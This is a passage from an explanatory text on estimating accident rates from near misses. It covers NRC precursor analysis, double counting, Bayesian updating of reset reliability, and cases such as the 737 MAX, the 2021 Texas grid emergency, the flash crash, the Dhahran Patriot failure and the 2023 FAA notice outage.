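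For a hidden defect, the calculation must also include how often the remaining barrier would have been needed, because nothing has yet tested it. Suppose technicians discover that the switch has been seized for six months, during which the gauge never stuck. The gauge sticks 0.25 times in six months on average, and the operator has a one in ten chance of failing each time, so the probability of an accident during that period was about 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. NRC would subtract the normal risk for those six months, but that is only 0.00025.

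### From events to an accident rate

To get from single events to a rate, analysts add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the time over which the events occurred:

**accident rate = sum of conditional accident probabilities ÷ years of operation**

Wheatley and colleagues set out the reasoning. If Cᵢ is an event that could lead to an accident, and pᵢ is its conditional accident probability, then

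expected accidents = Σ P(Cᵢ) × pᵢ ≈ Σ pᵢ over the events that happened

The exact sum includes everything that could go wrong, with each event weighted by its probability. Nobody knows all these probabilities, so the approximation uses the historical record instead. The more likely an event is, the more often it will appear in the record, and rare events will appear seldom or never.

With 100 tanks running for 20 years, the record covers 2,000 tank-years. Suppose it contains ten occasions when the gauge stuck and the switch failed, and that the operators closed the valve every time. Each occasion had a 0.1 conditional probability of an overflow, so the ten add up to one expected accident. The rate is therefore 1 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0005 per tank-year, which matches the rate from the event tree, although no tank has overflowed.

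The estimated accident rate is only as accurate as the assumption that operators fail one time in ten. If they fail half the time, the accident rate is five times as high. Ten successes in a row would be a reason to doubt such a high failure rate, but the estimator does not use that information.

### The first estimate for nuclear reactors

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. In 1978 a review committee recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to near misses as they happened. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, notes that the industry was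 unusually well placed for such a program because the law already required plants to report safety system failures.

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail, identified 169 precursors and ranked 52 of those as significant. Most of their event trees began with one of four failures: the loss of the main water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, the loss of grid power, a small coolant leak or a broken steam pipe. They used one set of trees for each of the two main US reactor designs. They estimated the barriers' failure rates from the same reports where they could.

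Minarick and Kukielka also allowed for the chance that operators would repair a failed system in time. They assumed a 90% chance if operators could easily fix it from the control room, and 50% if someone had to go to the equipment. These round figures were judgments, and they affect the result, since a 50% chance of repair halves the conditional probability.

The final estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For the roughly 70 reactors then operating in the United States, that would mean one accident every three to eight years. The estimate was 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure for core melts, although the two are not exactly comparable, since a core can be severely damaged without melting.

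Three events dominated the total. In March 1975 a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama burned through cables that safety equipment depended on. In March 1978 a dropped light bulb at Rancho Seco in California cut power to many of the instruments. A year later, Three Mile Island lost its main water supply and a relief valve stuck open, which led to the partial meltdown.

Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, shows how little the other precursors added to the yearly sums of probabilities. The Browns Ferry fire made up 93% of the 1975 sum, and Rancho Seco 86% of the 1978 sum. The 1979 sum was 1.05. Three Mile Island contributed 1, because the accident had happened, and more than 30 other precursors together contributed about 0.05. As Taylor points out, a yearly sum can exceed one because it is not a probability. It is closer to an expected number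 of accidents.

### Was the estimate too high?

NRC did not adopt the figure. In *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) sent a summary to the boards that ruled on reactor licenses and warned them that it did not represent NRC's position. Purple expected that changes NRC had already ordered would remove about 85% of the risk. That would still have left 0.3 to 0.7 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least five times the 1975 figure.

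The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, went much further and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) summarizes its reasons. The institute argued that the event trees did not match the equipment in actual plants, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. It also counted reactor-years up to 1982 but precursors only up to 1979, and assumed that the repairs made since Three Mile Island had worked.

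Some of these objections are stronger than others. A tree that leaves out a backup pump makes every event look worse than it was, so correcting it would lower the estimate for the 1970s. But adding years of operation without adding the precursors from those years lowers the rate no matter how safe the years were. Later repairs are a reason to lower a forecast for the 1980s, but they cannot show that the reactors of the 1970s were safer than Minarick and Kukielka thought. After considering the reviews, the contractors lowered their estimate by about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

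Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, took a middle position. Their independence was limited because they worked for Science Applications, which had done much of the original study. They thought the method was reasonable for ranking events, but that the overall figure was only a rough indicator of the industry's past performance and should not be used to predict the future. The figure combined data from different types of reactor, had no error bars and described plants that their owners had since modified.

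Minogue, who directed NRC's research office, largely agreed. The further an analyst goes along an event tree, the more the result depends on calculation rather than observation. Accidents are at the far end, so their estimated rate is the least reliable result. Even the inputs rested on little data. The failure rate of the backup water supply, one of the most important barriers, came from eight events. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from less than half to about twice the observed rate, before counting any other source of error.

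Minogue also compared the estimate with the average from published risk assessments of individual plants, about 0.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. He considered the two compatible if analysts left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that repairs had made such events much less likely.

That assumption may have been right about those three kinds of events, but leaving them out removes the period's only severe accident and its two closest calls. Before 1975 an analyst could have made the same assumption about the failures of the 1960s. A fair forecast for the 1980s would give the three events less weight, because the repairs helped somewhat, and would include some probability for kinds of failure that had not yet been seen.

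Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their failure rates for individual barriers were within a factor of ten of those in the 1975 study. Even smaller differences can multiply, since an accident becomes 27 times as likely if three barriers are each three times as likely to fail as expected. But Minogue thought the important differences between the two methods' results came from failures that were linked in ways the risk models could not represent. A cable fire, for example, can disable several barriers that look independent on a diagram.

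### Double counting

The estimator would have another flaw even if analysts knew every probability exactly. Suppose the 100 tanks have exactly the number of events the tree predicts for 2,000 tank-years, and an analyst scores all of them.

| Outcome | Events | Conditional accident probability | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch stopped the pump | 990 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Switch failed, operator closed the valve | 9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
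| Tank overflowed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2.89 |

There was one accident, as the tree predicts, but the scores add up to nearly three. The score of 0.001 for an event the switch stopped already includes the chance that the switch and the operator both fail. When both do fail in another event, the analyst counts that outcome again at a higher score. With three barriers, the sum would be nearly four times what it should be.

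To avoid this, the analyst can score every event at the same point in the tree. A thousand stuck gauges, each with a 0.001 chance of leading to an accident, give one expected accident. Ten failed switches at 0.1 each give the same total, as does the one overflow counted by itself. Adding the three figures would count the same expected accident three times.

Wheatley and colleagues argue that NRC's score of 1 for Three Mile Island is too high, because the relief valve could have closed and so the same initial failure would not have damaged the core every time. In the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report, William Cottrell, the director of the center that ran the study, wrote that this one accident accounted for about half of the estimate. He asked if anyone could say whether to expect such an accident every four years or every 100. He added that, by a simple calculation, the estimate might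 be two or three times too low or ten to 100 times too high.

However, overcounting Three Mile Island cannot alone explain the industry's factor of 30. If the accident made up half the total, scoring it at 0.1 instead of 1 would reduce the estimate by 45%. To reach a factor of 30, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco would also need much lower scores.

Statisticians have proposed several corrected estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares three of them with the plain sum for the years 1990 to 1993. The comparison can show how far the methods differ in practice, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true rate. Still, if the event trees are complete, the plain sum is more likely to be too high than too low.

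### The record since Three Mile Island

The risk seems to have fallen after the 1970s, whatever the right figure was for that decade. Sattison estimates 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981, about a fourteenth of his estimate of 2.3 for the previous 11 years. Taylor found that events with a conditional probability above 0.1 had disappeared in the 1980s, while the mildest ones kept occurring at a fairly steady rate, so someone who only counted precursors would have missed much of the improvement.

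Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the US rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, and think it is now below 0.1 per 1,000 reactor-years. They also make a cruder estimate without event trees. Commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had five core damage accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. That is a rate of 0.33 per 1,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1. The interval counts the Fukushima reactors as three separate accidents, although one tsunami flooded them all. Counting them as one would lower the rate to 0.2.

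The program still publishes its results, most recently in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reviews the decade from 2015 to 2024. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts studied 24 of them closely and found nine precursors, and an inspection found a tenth. The ten-year total was 74 precursors, the lowest for any decade since the program began.

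Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk, each contributing on average about 67 times as much as the average of the other 72. In both, a plant lost grid power, and the conditional probability was at least one in 10,000. A more typical loss of grid power, at the South Texas plant in July 2024, had a conditional probability of four in a million.

The total is therefore sensitive to chance and to errors in analyzing very few events. If one of the two had happened a year before the decade began, the ten-year risk would have been about a third lower, even though the plants would have been no safer. Trends in the number of precursors are steadier, but most precursors contribute little risk. Hunter finds no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors, but he notes 16 failures of emergency diesel generators in three years, which equals the highest number on record.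 Plants rely on those generators when they lose grid power, so these failures may matter more than the low total.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Analysts can score a near miss correctly and still underestimate the immediate danger if the fault that caused it has not been repaired. This happened in October 2018 with a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. An automatic system called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the one it was using was wrong by about 21 degrees. As at the Taum Sauk reservoir, the controller worked correctly but received false data.

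On October 28, on a flight from Bali to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots, who had an off-duty colleague with them in the cockpit, eventually cut power to the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. Mechanics worked on the plane overnight but left the faulty sensor in place. The next morning another crew encountered the same fault and did not cut the power. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

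In the event tree for these flights, a sensor gives a false reading, MCAS acts on it, and the crew either regains control or doesn't. The conditional accident probability of the October 28 flight was the chance that a crew would fail to regain control. To apply the estimator, an analyst would divide that probability by the number of flights the MAX fleet had made, which would give a small risk per flight. But this plane's sensor was already broken, so its next flight faced nearly the full conditional probability.

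The FAA issued an emergency order on November 7 reminding pilots how to respond to the fault. In December its analysts estimated that without a permanent fix, the fault would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The calculation, which a US House committee made public a year later, assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

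Fifteen fatal accidents sounds like an obvious reason to ground a fleet, but most of them would have been decades away. Suppose the fleet eventually included 4,800 planes that each flew for 30 years:

15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 accident per 9,600 plane-years

About 350 planes were in service that winter, so they would accumulate roughly 120 plane-years in four months. At this rate, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1 in 80. The FAA may have thought that acceptable for a short period, but a 1 in 80 chance of losing an airliner with everyone aboard is very high by the standards of commercial aviation.

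On March 10, 2019, four months after the order, MCAS received false data during an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed within minutes, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX over the next few days.

One crash is good reason to look for the weakest assumption behind a 1-in-80 estimate, though it does not prove the estimate wrong. If half of all crews failed to regain control instead of one in 100, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, the expected number of crashes in those four months would rise from 0.012 to about 0.6, making a crash nearly as likely as not. The FAA already had some evidence for a figure closer to one half, since one of the two Lion Air crews had failed. But those crews had not seen the emergency order, so the FAA had some reason to expect later crews to do better.

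The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor, as the order instructed. But the plane was flying too fast for them to move the controls far enough by hand, and they turned the power back on. An event tree that treats a plane as safe once the crew has cut the power has no branch that leads to this accident.

### Accidents that are not in the tree

Analysts can calculate a conditional probability only for a path that is in a model. Wheatley and colleagues report that NRC's models did not capture 30% of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Sattison reports that in 1990 the program identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyze or the reports lacked information. Each event set aside adds zero to a sum of conditional probabilities. These omissions make the estimate too low, while double counting makes it too high, and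 nobody can say in advance which error is larger.

An analysis can leave out whole categories of causes. When Taylor reported the falling trend in 1992, he warned that the data left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. In 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami led to the core damage at Fukushima Daiichi. The neighboring plant, Fukushima Daini, also flooded, but one of its four outside power lines survived and the operators kept the reactors cool. Wheatley and colleagues consider Daini a good example of a true near miss, but an analyst whose trees contained no floods could not have included it.

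The space shuttle provides evidence over a longer period. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) reports that early in the program, NASA's models accounted for only a small fraction of the risk that the shuttle's flights eventually revealed. Hot gas leaking past a seal destroyed Challenger in 1986, and a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Everett and Dezfuli say that models typically miss accidents like these, in which parts affect each other in ways their designers never intended or the organization contributes to the failure.

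They suggest giving the unknown causes a probability of their own. The analyst first decides how likely the system is to fail from any cause, using the record of similar systems. If that total is P(total) and the modeled causes account for P(known), then, assuming that known and unknown causes are independent,

P(unknown) = [P(total) − P(known)] ÷ [1 − P(known)]

Everett and Dezfuli note that even the best launch rockets have failed about once in 200 launches. Suppose the model for a new rocket gives a failure probability of one in 1,000. Without good reason to think this rocket is better than all the earlier ones, the probability of failure from unknown causes is (0.005 − 0.001) ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.004. About 80% of the risk would then come from causes missing from the model. Eliminating the known risks would only lower the failure probability from 0.005 to about 0.004. More testing might do more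 good because it can expose causes that nobody has thought of.

This is a more useful form of Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for "other" scenarios, but it depends on having similar systems to compare. Rockets have decades of launches to draw on, but when there are no closely similar systems, the total is a guess. The formula then turns that guess into a precise-looking number for the unknown part.

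Near misses can also reveal some of the accident paths missing from risk models. When an event did not fit the standard trees, Minarick and Kukielka drew a new one for it. Minogue wrote that the Rancho Seco incident, in which the loss of instruments led the reactor to cool too quickly, arguably belonged to a class of accidents that risk models had never included. The incident did not damage the core, but it helped prompt an NRC research program on what sudden cooling under pressure could do to a reactor vessel.

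## What a successful reset shows about the next failure

The precursor estimator uses fixed failure probabilities, so ten successful rescues at the tank did not change them. But a near miss is also evidence about those probabilities. The failure is a reason to think the system is more dangerous than previously thought, but the rescue is a reason to think it is safer, and either can outweigh the other.

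### Two unknown quantities

Take a system with a single barrier, a reset. Initiating failures happen L times a year on average, and the reset fails with probability q, so

**accident rate = L × q**

These are the λ and P of the basic equation, given new letters because the analyst now treats both as uncertain. In *On the inclusion of precursor and near miss events in quantitative risk assessments* (1990), Kaplan, one of the two consultants behind the three questions about risk, argued for applying Bayes' theorem to these events. Bier and Mosleh examined what precursors and near misses imply for assessing and managing risk in *The analysis of accident precursors and near misses* (1990). The model below is a simple Bayesian one.

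Splitting the accident rate into parts lets analysts collect evidence on each part. Some of the errors may also cancel, as the forecasting expert J. Scott Armstrong argued in a passage that the National Academy of Engineering quotes.

For L, analysts usually choose a gamma distribution with shape a and exposure b. It works like a record of a failures in b years, even if no such record exists, and its average is a ÷ b. After k more failures in T more years, the average becomes (a + k) ÷ (b + T). *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often power sources on the British grid disconnect unexpectedly. The cable link to France did so 53 times in four years, so its estimated rate depends mostly on its own record. Some wind farms had no such disconnections, so a plain count would give them a rate of zero. The gamma distribution gives them a low rate based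 on what is known about wind farms in general.

The usual choice for q is a beta distribution, which works like a record of past failures and successes. Beta(1,1) represents one of each and makes every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its average is one half, and a single success lowers that to one third. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes Beta(1,1) as a starting point that is common in safety work and generally conservative.

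### The same near miss in two systems

Suppose two systems each have one initiating failure in ten years, and the reset works both times. Beforehand, analysts expected one failure per century in each system and knew nothing about the resets, so q starts at Beta(1,1) for both. They had more evidence about the failure rate of the familiar system, perhaps because many similar units are in service. Their estimate for the new system is equivalent to seeing one failure in 100 years of experience (a = 1, b = 100), and their estimate for the familiar system is equivalent to seeing ten failures in 1,000 years (a = 10, b = 1,000).

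| | New system | Familiar system |
|---|---|---|
| L before | 1 ÷ 100 = 0.0100 | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0100 |
| L after the near miss | 2 ÷ 110 = 0.0182 | 11 ÷ 1,010 = 0.0109 |
| q before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| q after the near miss | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Accident rate before | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Accident rate after the near miss | 0.0061 | 0.0036 |
| Accident rate if the decade had been quiet | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |

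The same event raises the estimated accident rate by about a fifth in the new system and lowers it by more than a quarter in the familiar one. In the new system, one more failure nearly doubles the evidence that failures happen. An eleventh failure after ten hardly changes L in the familiar system, so the analysts there mainly learn that the reset can work. For them, a near miss is better news than a decade without failures, in which they would have learned nothing about the reset.

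We can write the rule for any starting point. If the beta distribution is worth n past attempts at a reset, one averted failure in T years multiplies the estimated accident rate by

(1 + 1/a) × b/(b + T) × n/(n + 1)

When T is short compared with b, the middle factor is close to 1, so a near miss raises the estimate if the analyst had seen fewer initiating failures (a) than reset attempts (n), and lowers it if the analyst had seen more. This is because the quantity that was less well known changes more.

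Real systems are often closer to the new one in this respect, because staff can test a reset far more often than they see the failure it guards against. NRC training material on the loss of grid power at reactors gives the rate a gamma distribution worth 1.58 events in 44 reactor-years. It gives the chance that a backup generator won't start a beta distribution worth about one failure in 191 attempts. Suppose a plant then loses grid power once in ten years and the generator starts. The estimated rate of losing both rises from 1.8 to 2.4 per 10,000 reactor-years, because one more start adds almost nothing to the 191 attempts. (Losing both would not necessarily damage the core, since plants have other generators.)

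Safety managers and the people they work with may draw opposite lessons from the same successful reset partly because some are surer than others of how often the reset fails. Someone who thinks they know the failure rate will see the event as a warning, while someone who has no idea will reasonably conclude that the reset works better than they feared.

Grilo (2024) argues in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* that the more near misses there have been, the less likely the next one is to end badly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in a dangerous year is either 50% or 5%. Twenty dangerous years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if it is 5%. Grilo is right about q, but the accident rate also depends on L, the rate at which dangerous years occur. If the new system in the table had ten near misses in its ten years, q would fall from one half to one twelfth,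 but L would be eleven times its value after a quiet decade. The estimated accident rate would be 0.0083 a year, well above the 0.0061 after a single near miss.

### When failures and resets go wrong together

Multiplying the two averages is correct only if L and q are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the other. Bad conditions often raise both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe cold covers 10% of the time. In the cold, failures come at a rate of 0.1 a year and the reset fails half the time. In mild weather they come at 0.01 a year and the reset fails one time in 100. The averages over the year are L = 0.019 and q = 0.059, which multiply to 0.0011 accidents a year. The true rate is

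0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051,

more than four times as high.

A routine test program would lead to this mistake, since most of its tests would take place in mild weather. Real emergencies give the right value of q, 0.27 here, because they happen disproportionately in the cold. But they are rare, so analysts often have to choose between many tests under easy conditions and a handful of emergencies under realistic ones.

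### How little five successes prove

If a reset fails with probability q, the chance that it works five times running is (1 − q)⁵. To find how large q could be without making such a run too surprising, we set this to 5%:

(1 − q)⁵ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

After five successes in five attempts, a reset's chance of failure could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A reset with that failure rate would succeed five times in a row about one time in 20. Ten successes in a row lower the limit to 26%. It takes 59 to get below 5%, and 299 to get below 1%.

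The Bayesian calculation gives only a slightly more favorable result. With a Beta(1,1) prior, five successes give an average q of one in seven and a 95% chance that q is below 39%. An analyst who knows the equipment can do better by basing the prior on that knowledge. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) treats a case with the same record, the five European cargo spacecraft that burned up on returning from the International Space Station, none of which exploded during re-entry. Combining that record with expert judgment about how an explosion could start gave an average explosion probability of 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 25%.

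The five re-entries lowered the average estimate of the explosion risk but made the analysts less certain of it, because the experts had thought an explosion more likely than the record suggested. New evidence usually narrows the range of an estimate, but evidence that contradicts what the analyst believed can justifiably widen it.

All these limits depend on the attempts being alike. Five rescues by five different crews, with equipment that changed in between, are weaker evidence about the next attempt than the formula implies.

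### The time margin

A count of successes also ignores how narrow they were. A reset works only if

**detection time + decision time + action time < time until harm is unavoidable**

Two resets can have the same success record but different time margins. For example, each may have succeeded in its only attempt, one with an hour to spare and the other with a second.

The best-known measured margin comes from Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates most of the state's grid. Early on February 15, 2021, that grid came within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of a limit beyond which all of it might have collapsed. It runs on alternating current at 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Running slowly can damage a generator, so relays disconnect it if the frequency stays too low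 for too long. In Texas, relays were set to disconnect about 17,000 megawatts (MW) of generation after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz.

Cold weather, not a software fault, started the trouble. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) found no single cause and reported that plants of every type failed. Between noon on February 14 and noon the next day, the gas-fired capacity out of service rose from 12,000 to 25,000 MW. Equipment froze, and the gas supply was failing days before ERCOT cut anyone's power. Demand was also about 9,600 MW higher than in ERCOT's most extreme winter scenario. Texas could import little more than 1,000 MW from neighboring grids, so operators had to order utilities to disconnect customers to bring demand down to the shrinking supply.

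The control system's readings were correct, and ERCOT knew about the shortage long before the crisis. The *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and federal regulators, traces the grid's frequency minute by minute.

| Time (a.m.) | Frequency | Total disconnection ordered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
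| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 | Falls below 59.4 Hz; nine-minute delay begins | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz, the lowest point | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | Rises above 59.4 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Still rising | 10,500 MW |
| 2:02 | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

The frequency spent 4 minutes and 23 seconds below 59.4 Hz, which left 4 minutes and 37 seconds of the nine.

Most of the time was spent deciding and acting. The operators began with small cuts, understandably, because every cut left people without heat on one of the coldest nights in decades. The first cut seemed to work, bringing the frequency back to 60 Hz in six minutes. But plants kept failing, and between 1:44 and 1:49 another five shut down or reduced their output to zero, removing 1,712 MW of supply. The cuts also took time to carry out. By 1:54 ERCOT had ordered utilities to disconnect 5,000 MW, but demand was only about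 2,700 MW lower than at 1:20.

If the large cut had also taken six minutes, and ERCOT had ordered it only once the frequency crossed 59.4 Hz, the margin would have been three minutes. The operators gained some time by ordering the 3,000 MW cut about a minute before the delay began.

### How firm was the nine-minute limit?

T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical* compares ERCOT's account of how close the grid came to collapse with measurements from a separate network of instruments that Mack Grady, an engineering professor at Baylor University, had set up around the state. Both show that the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. The separate measurements matter because ERCOT was facing harsh criticism when it announced the near collapse, and some engineers suspected it was trying to change the subject.

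The nine-minute allowance, however, applied only while the frequency stayed between 58.4 and 59.4 Hz. Below that range the relays would have acted sooner, so one more large failure could have used up the allowance at once. At 1:18, the loss of a plant producing 133 MW lowered the frequency by 0.031 Hz. At that rate, losing 1,300 MW would have lowered it by about 0.3 Hz, and Texas did lose that much nuclear capacity later that morning.

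A fall that steep would have set off automatic load shedding, which starts at 59.3 Hz by disconnecting 5% of demand. This might have been a second barrier, but the lowest frequency of the night was 59.304 Hz, just above the trigger. For more than four minutes, the frequency was low enough for the generators' relays to be counting down but not low enough to trigger automatic load shedding, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the operators. T&D World reports that the automatic system disconnected 6,500 MW. NERC's more detailed account puts the figure at 276 MW, from a few relays that acted slightly early. The difference matters for q because, by NERC's figure, February 15 tested the operators but hardly tested the automatic system.

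The least certain part is what would have happened at the end of the nine minutes. The 17,000 MW at risk was 28% of the power then being generated. The first automatic block would have disconnected roughly 3,100 MW of demand, and later blocks more. In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, ERCOT's chief executive, Magness (2021), told Congress it was unclear whether these disconnections would have stopped the collapse. According to NERC, they could even have made things worse by pushing voltage or frequency too high, which would have tripped more generators. NERC also says that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread. It says that losing the 17,000 MW could "potentially" have caused a total blackout, which seems right, although a total blackout was probably more likely than not.

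An analyst can turn the margin into a rough probability. ERCOT needed 4 minutes and 23 seconds, about half of the nine minutes available. Suppose that was a typical time, and that on two nights out of three a similar crew would take between two thirds of it and one and a half times as long. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, the crew would take more than nine minutes on 4% of such nights. If two nights in three fell between half and double the typical time, the figure would be 15%. With an 80% chance of collapse once the time ran out, the conditional accident probability would be 3% to 12%. The spread and the 80% are invented and can't be estimated from one night. Drills could at least show how much the response time varies.

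### The alternative in Texas

After a total collapse, ERCOT would have had to attempt a black start, which it had never done. Magness expected no customer to have grid power for several days to several weeks. He had an interest in making a collapse sound bad, and Spain and Portugal needed only 12 to 16 hours to restore power in 2025. But they restarted in mild weather, while in Texas the cold that caused the shortage had also weakened the state's ability to restart its grid. T&D World reports that six of the state's 13 black-start units had outages during the storm. Links like this between L and q make their separate averages misleading.

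The reset was itself harmful. Hundreds of Texans died in the storm and its long outages, and at the worst point utilities had disconnected 20,000 MW. A complete collapse would have spread the same conditions to everyone on the grid. A two-week collapse might have killed 4,000 to 20,000 people, based on the earlier estimate for an outage of that length, so the operators may have prevented deaths on that scale.

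Regulators were still working on the black-start problem almost two years after the storm. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022) shows that a team was planning to study the black-start units in early 2023. There were also proposals for new links to the neighboring grids, 2,000 MW to the east and 1,500 MW to the west.

### A five-second pause

Some failures happen too fast for any operator to respond. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which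 raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Buyers withdrew, and the price fell 1.7% in the last 15 seconds before the market paused.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had designed this pause to prevent a chain reaction in which falling prices set off automatic sell orders that push prices down further. Buyers returned during the pause, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose.

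The selling program kept running after the pause, until about 2:51. The pause seems to have worked by interrupting the feedback between falling prices and further selling for long enough for people to reconsider and programs to adjust. We can't be sure of that from a single event, since buyers might have come back anyway. It would also be wrong to count the pause as a success for the whole market, because it covered futures and left most of the market, including individual shares, without that protection. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40.

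### A restart that nobody ordered

Nineteen years earlier, soldiers had plenty of time for a reset but did not know they needed one. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the area never fired at it.

The US General Accounting Office explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, and this one cut the number off after 24 bits, losing about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. After 100 hours of continuous running,

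100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The radar used the time to predict where an incoming missile would appear next. A timing error of a third of a second made it search almost 700 meters from the right place, so the computer discarded the Scud as a false detection.

Restarting the computer set the count back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. The error became dangerous only after about 20 hours, so a daily restart at a quiet moment would nearly have been enough. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the error to about 55 meters. Of the three parts of the response, action was quick, but detection never happened. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks before the attack. On February 21, the Army office responsible for the Patriot warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. It had assumed that nobody would run a battery that long without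 a break. Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

It is less clear whether a restart would have saved the 28 soldiers. It would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but experts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed in that war. The time margin shows whether a barrier had time to act, but the analyst must still allow for the chance that it acts and fails.

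### A backup with the same fault

On January 11, 2023, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for about an hour and a half because it could no longer rely on the system that sends pilots notices about closed runways and other hazards. The system had failed the previous afternoon. According to the FAA, contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronize the main database and its backup. Staff kept flights going overnight with a telephone line, but it could not handle the morning traffic.

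Technicians found the same corrupt file in the main system and the backup. After a restart early that morning, the system still did not send out the notices reliably. A restart clears a computer's working memory but then reloads its stored data, which is where the fault was.

The backup was in most respects a well-designed barrier. It was already in place and kept closely up to date, which is what an operator needs if the main machine breaks down. But it was useless against a corrupt file, because the copying that kept it current also copied the fault. In the common-cause formula, β was small for broken hardware and close to 1 for bad data. The FAA later delayed copying to one of its backup databases by an hour, which gives staff time to notice an error before it spreads.

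### Three things to ask about a reset that worked

Before adding a successful reset to the record for q, an analyst should ask whether people designed it in advance or improvised it, whether it was independent of the fault, and whether it removed the cause.

| Reset | Designed in advance? | Independent of the fault? | Removed the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021: disconnecting customers | Yes, but operators chose when and how much | Partly | No, the cold continued |
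| Flash crash, 2010: five-second pause | Yes, fully automatic | Yes | No, but it interrupted the feedback |
| Dhahran, 1991: restart not carried out | Available, but with no schedule | Yes | Only until the error built up again |
| Flight notices, 2023: restart and backup | Yes | No, the backup had the same file | No |

A designed reset will probably be available next time, but an improvised one may depend on a person who won't be there, like the off-duty pilot on the Lion Air flight the day before the crash. If the rescue cannot be repeated, the near miss is evidence about L but provides almost none about q. For the two systems compared earlier, q would stay at one half, and the estimated accident rate would rise to 0.0091 a year in the new system and 0.0054 in the familiar one. The near miss would then slightly raise the estimate for the familiar system instead of lowering it, because the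 analyst would no longer count a lucky reset as evidence that resets work. For cases in between, an analyst can count the success as a fraction of an attempt, though the fraction is a judgment.

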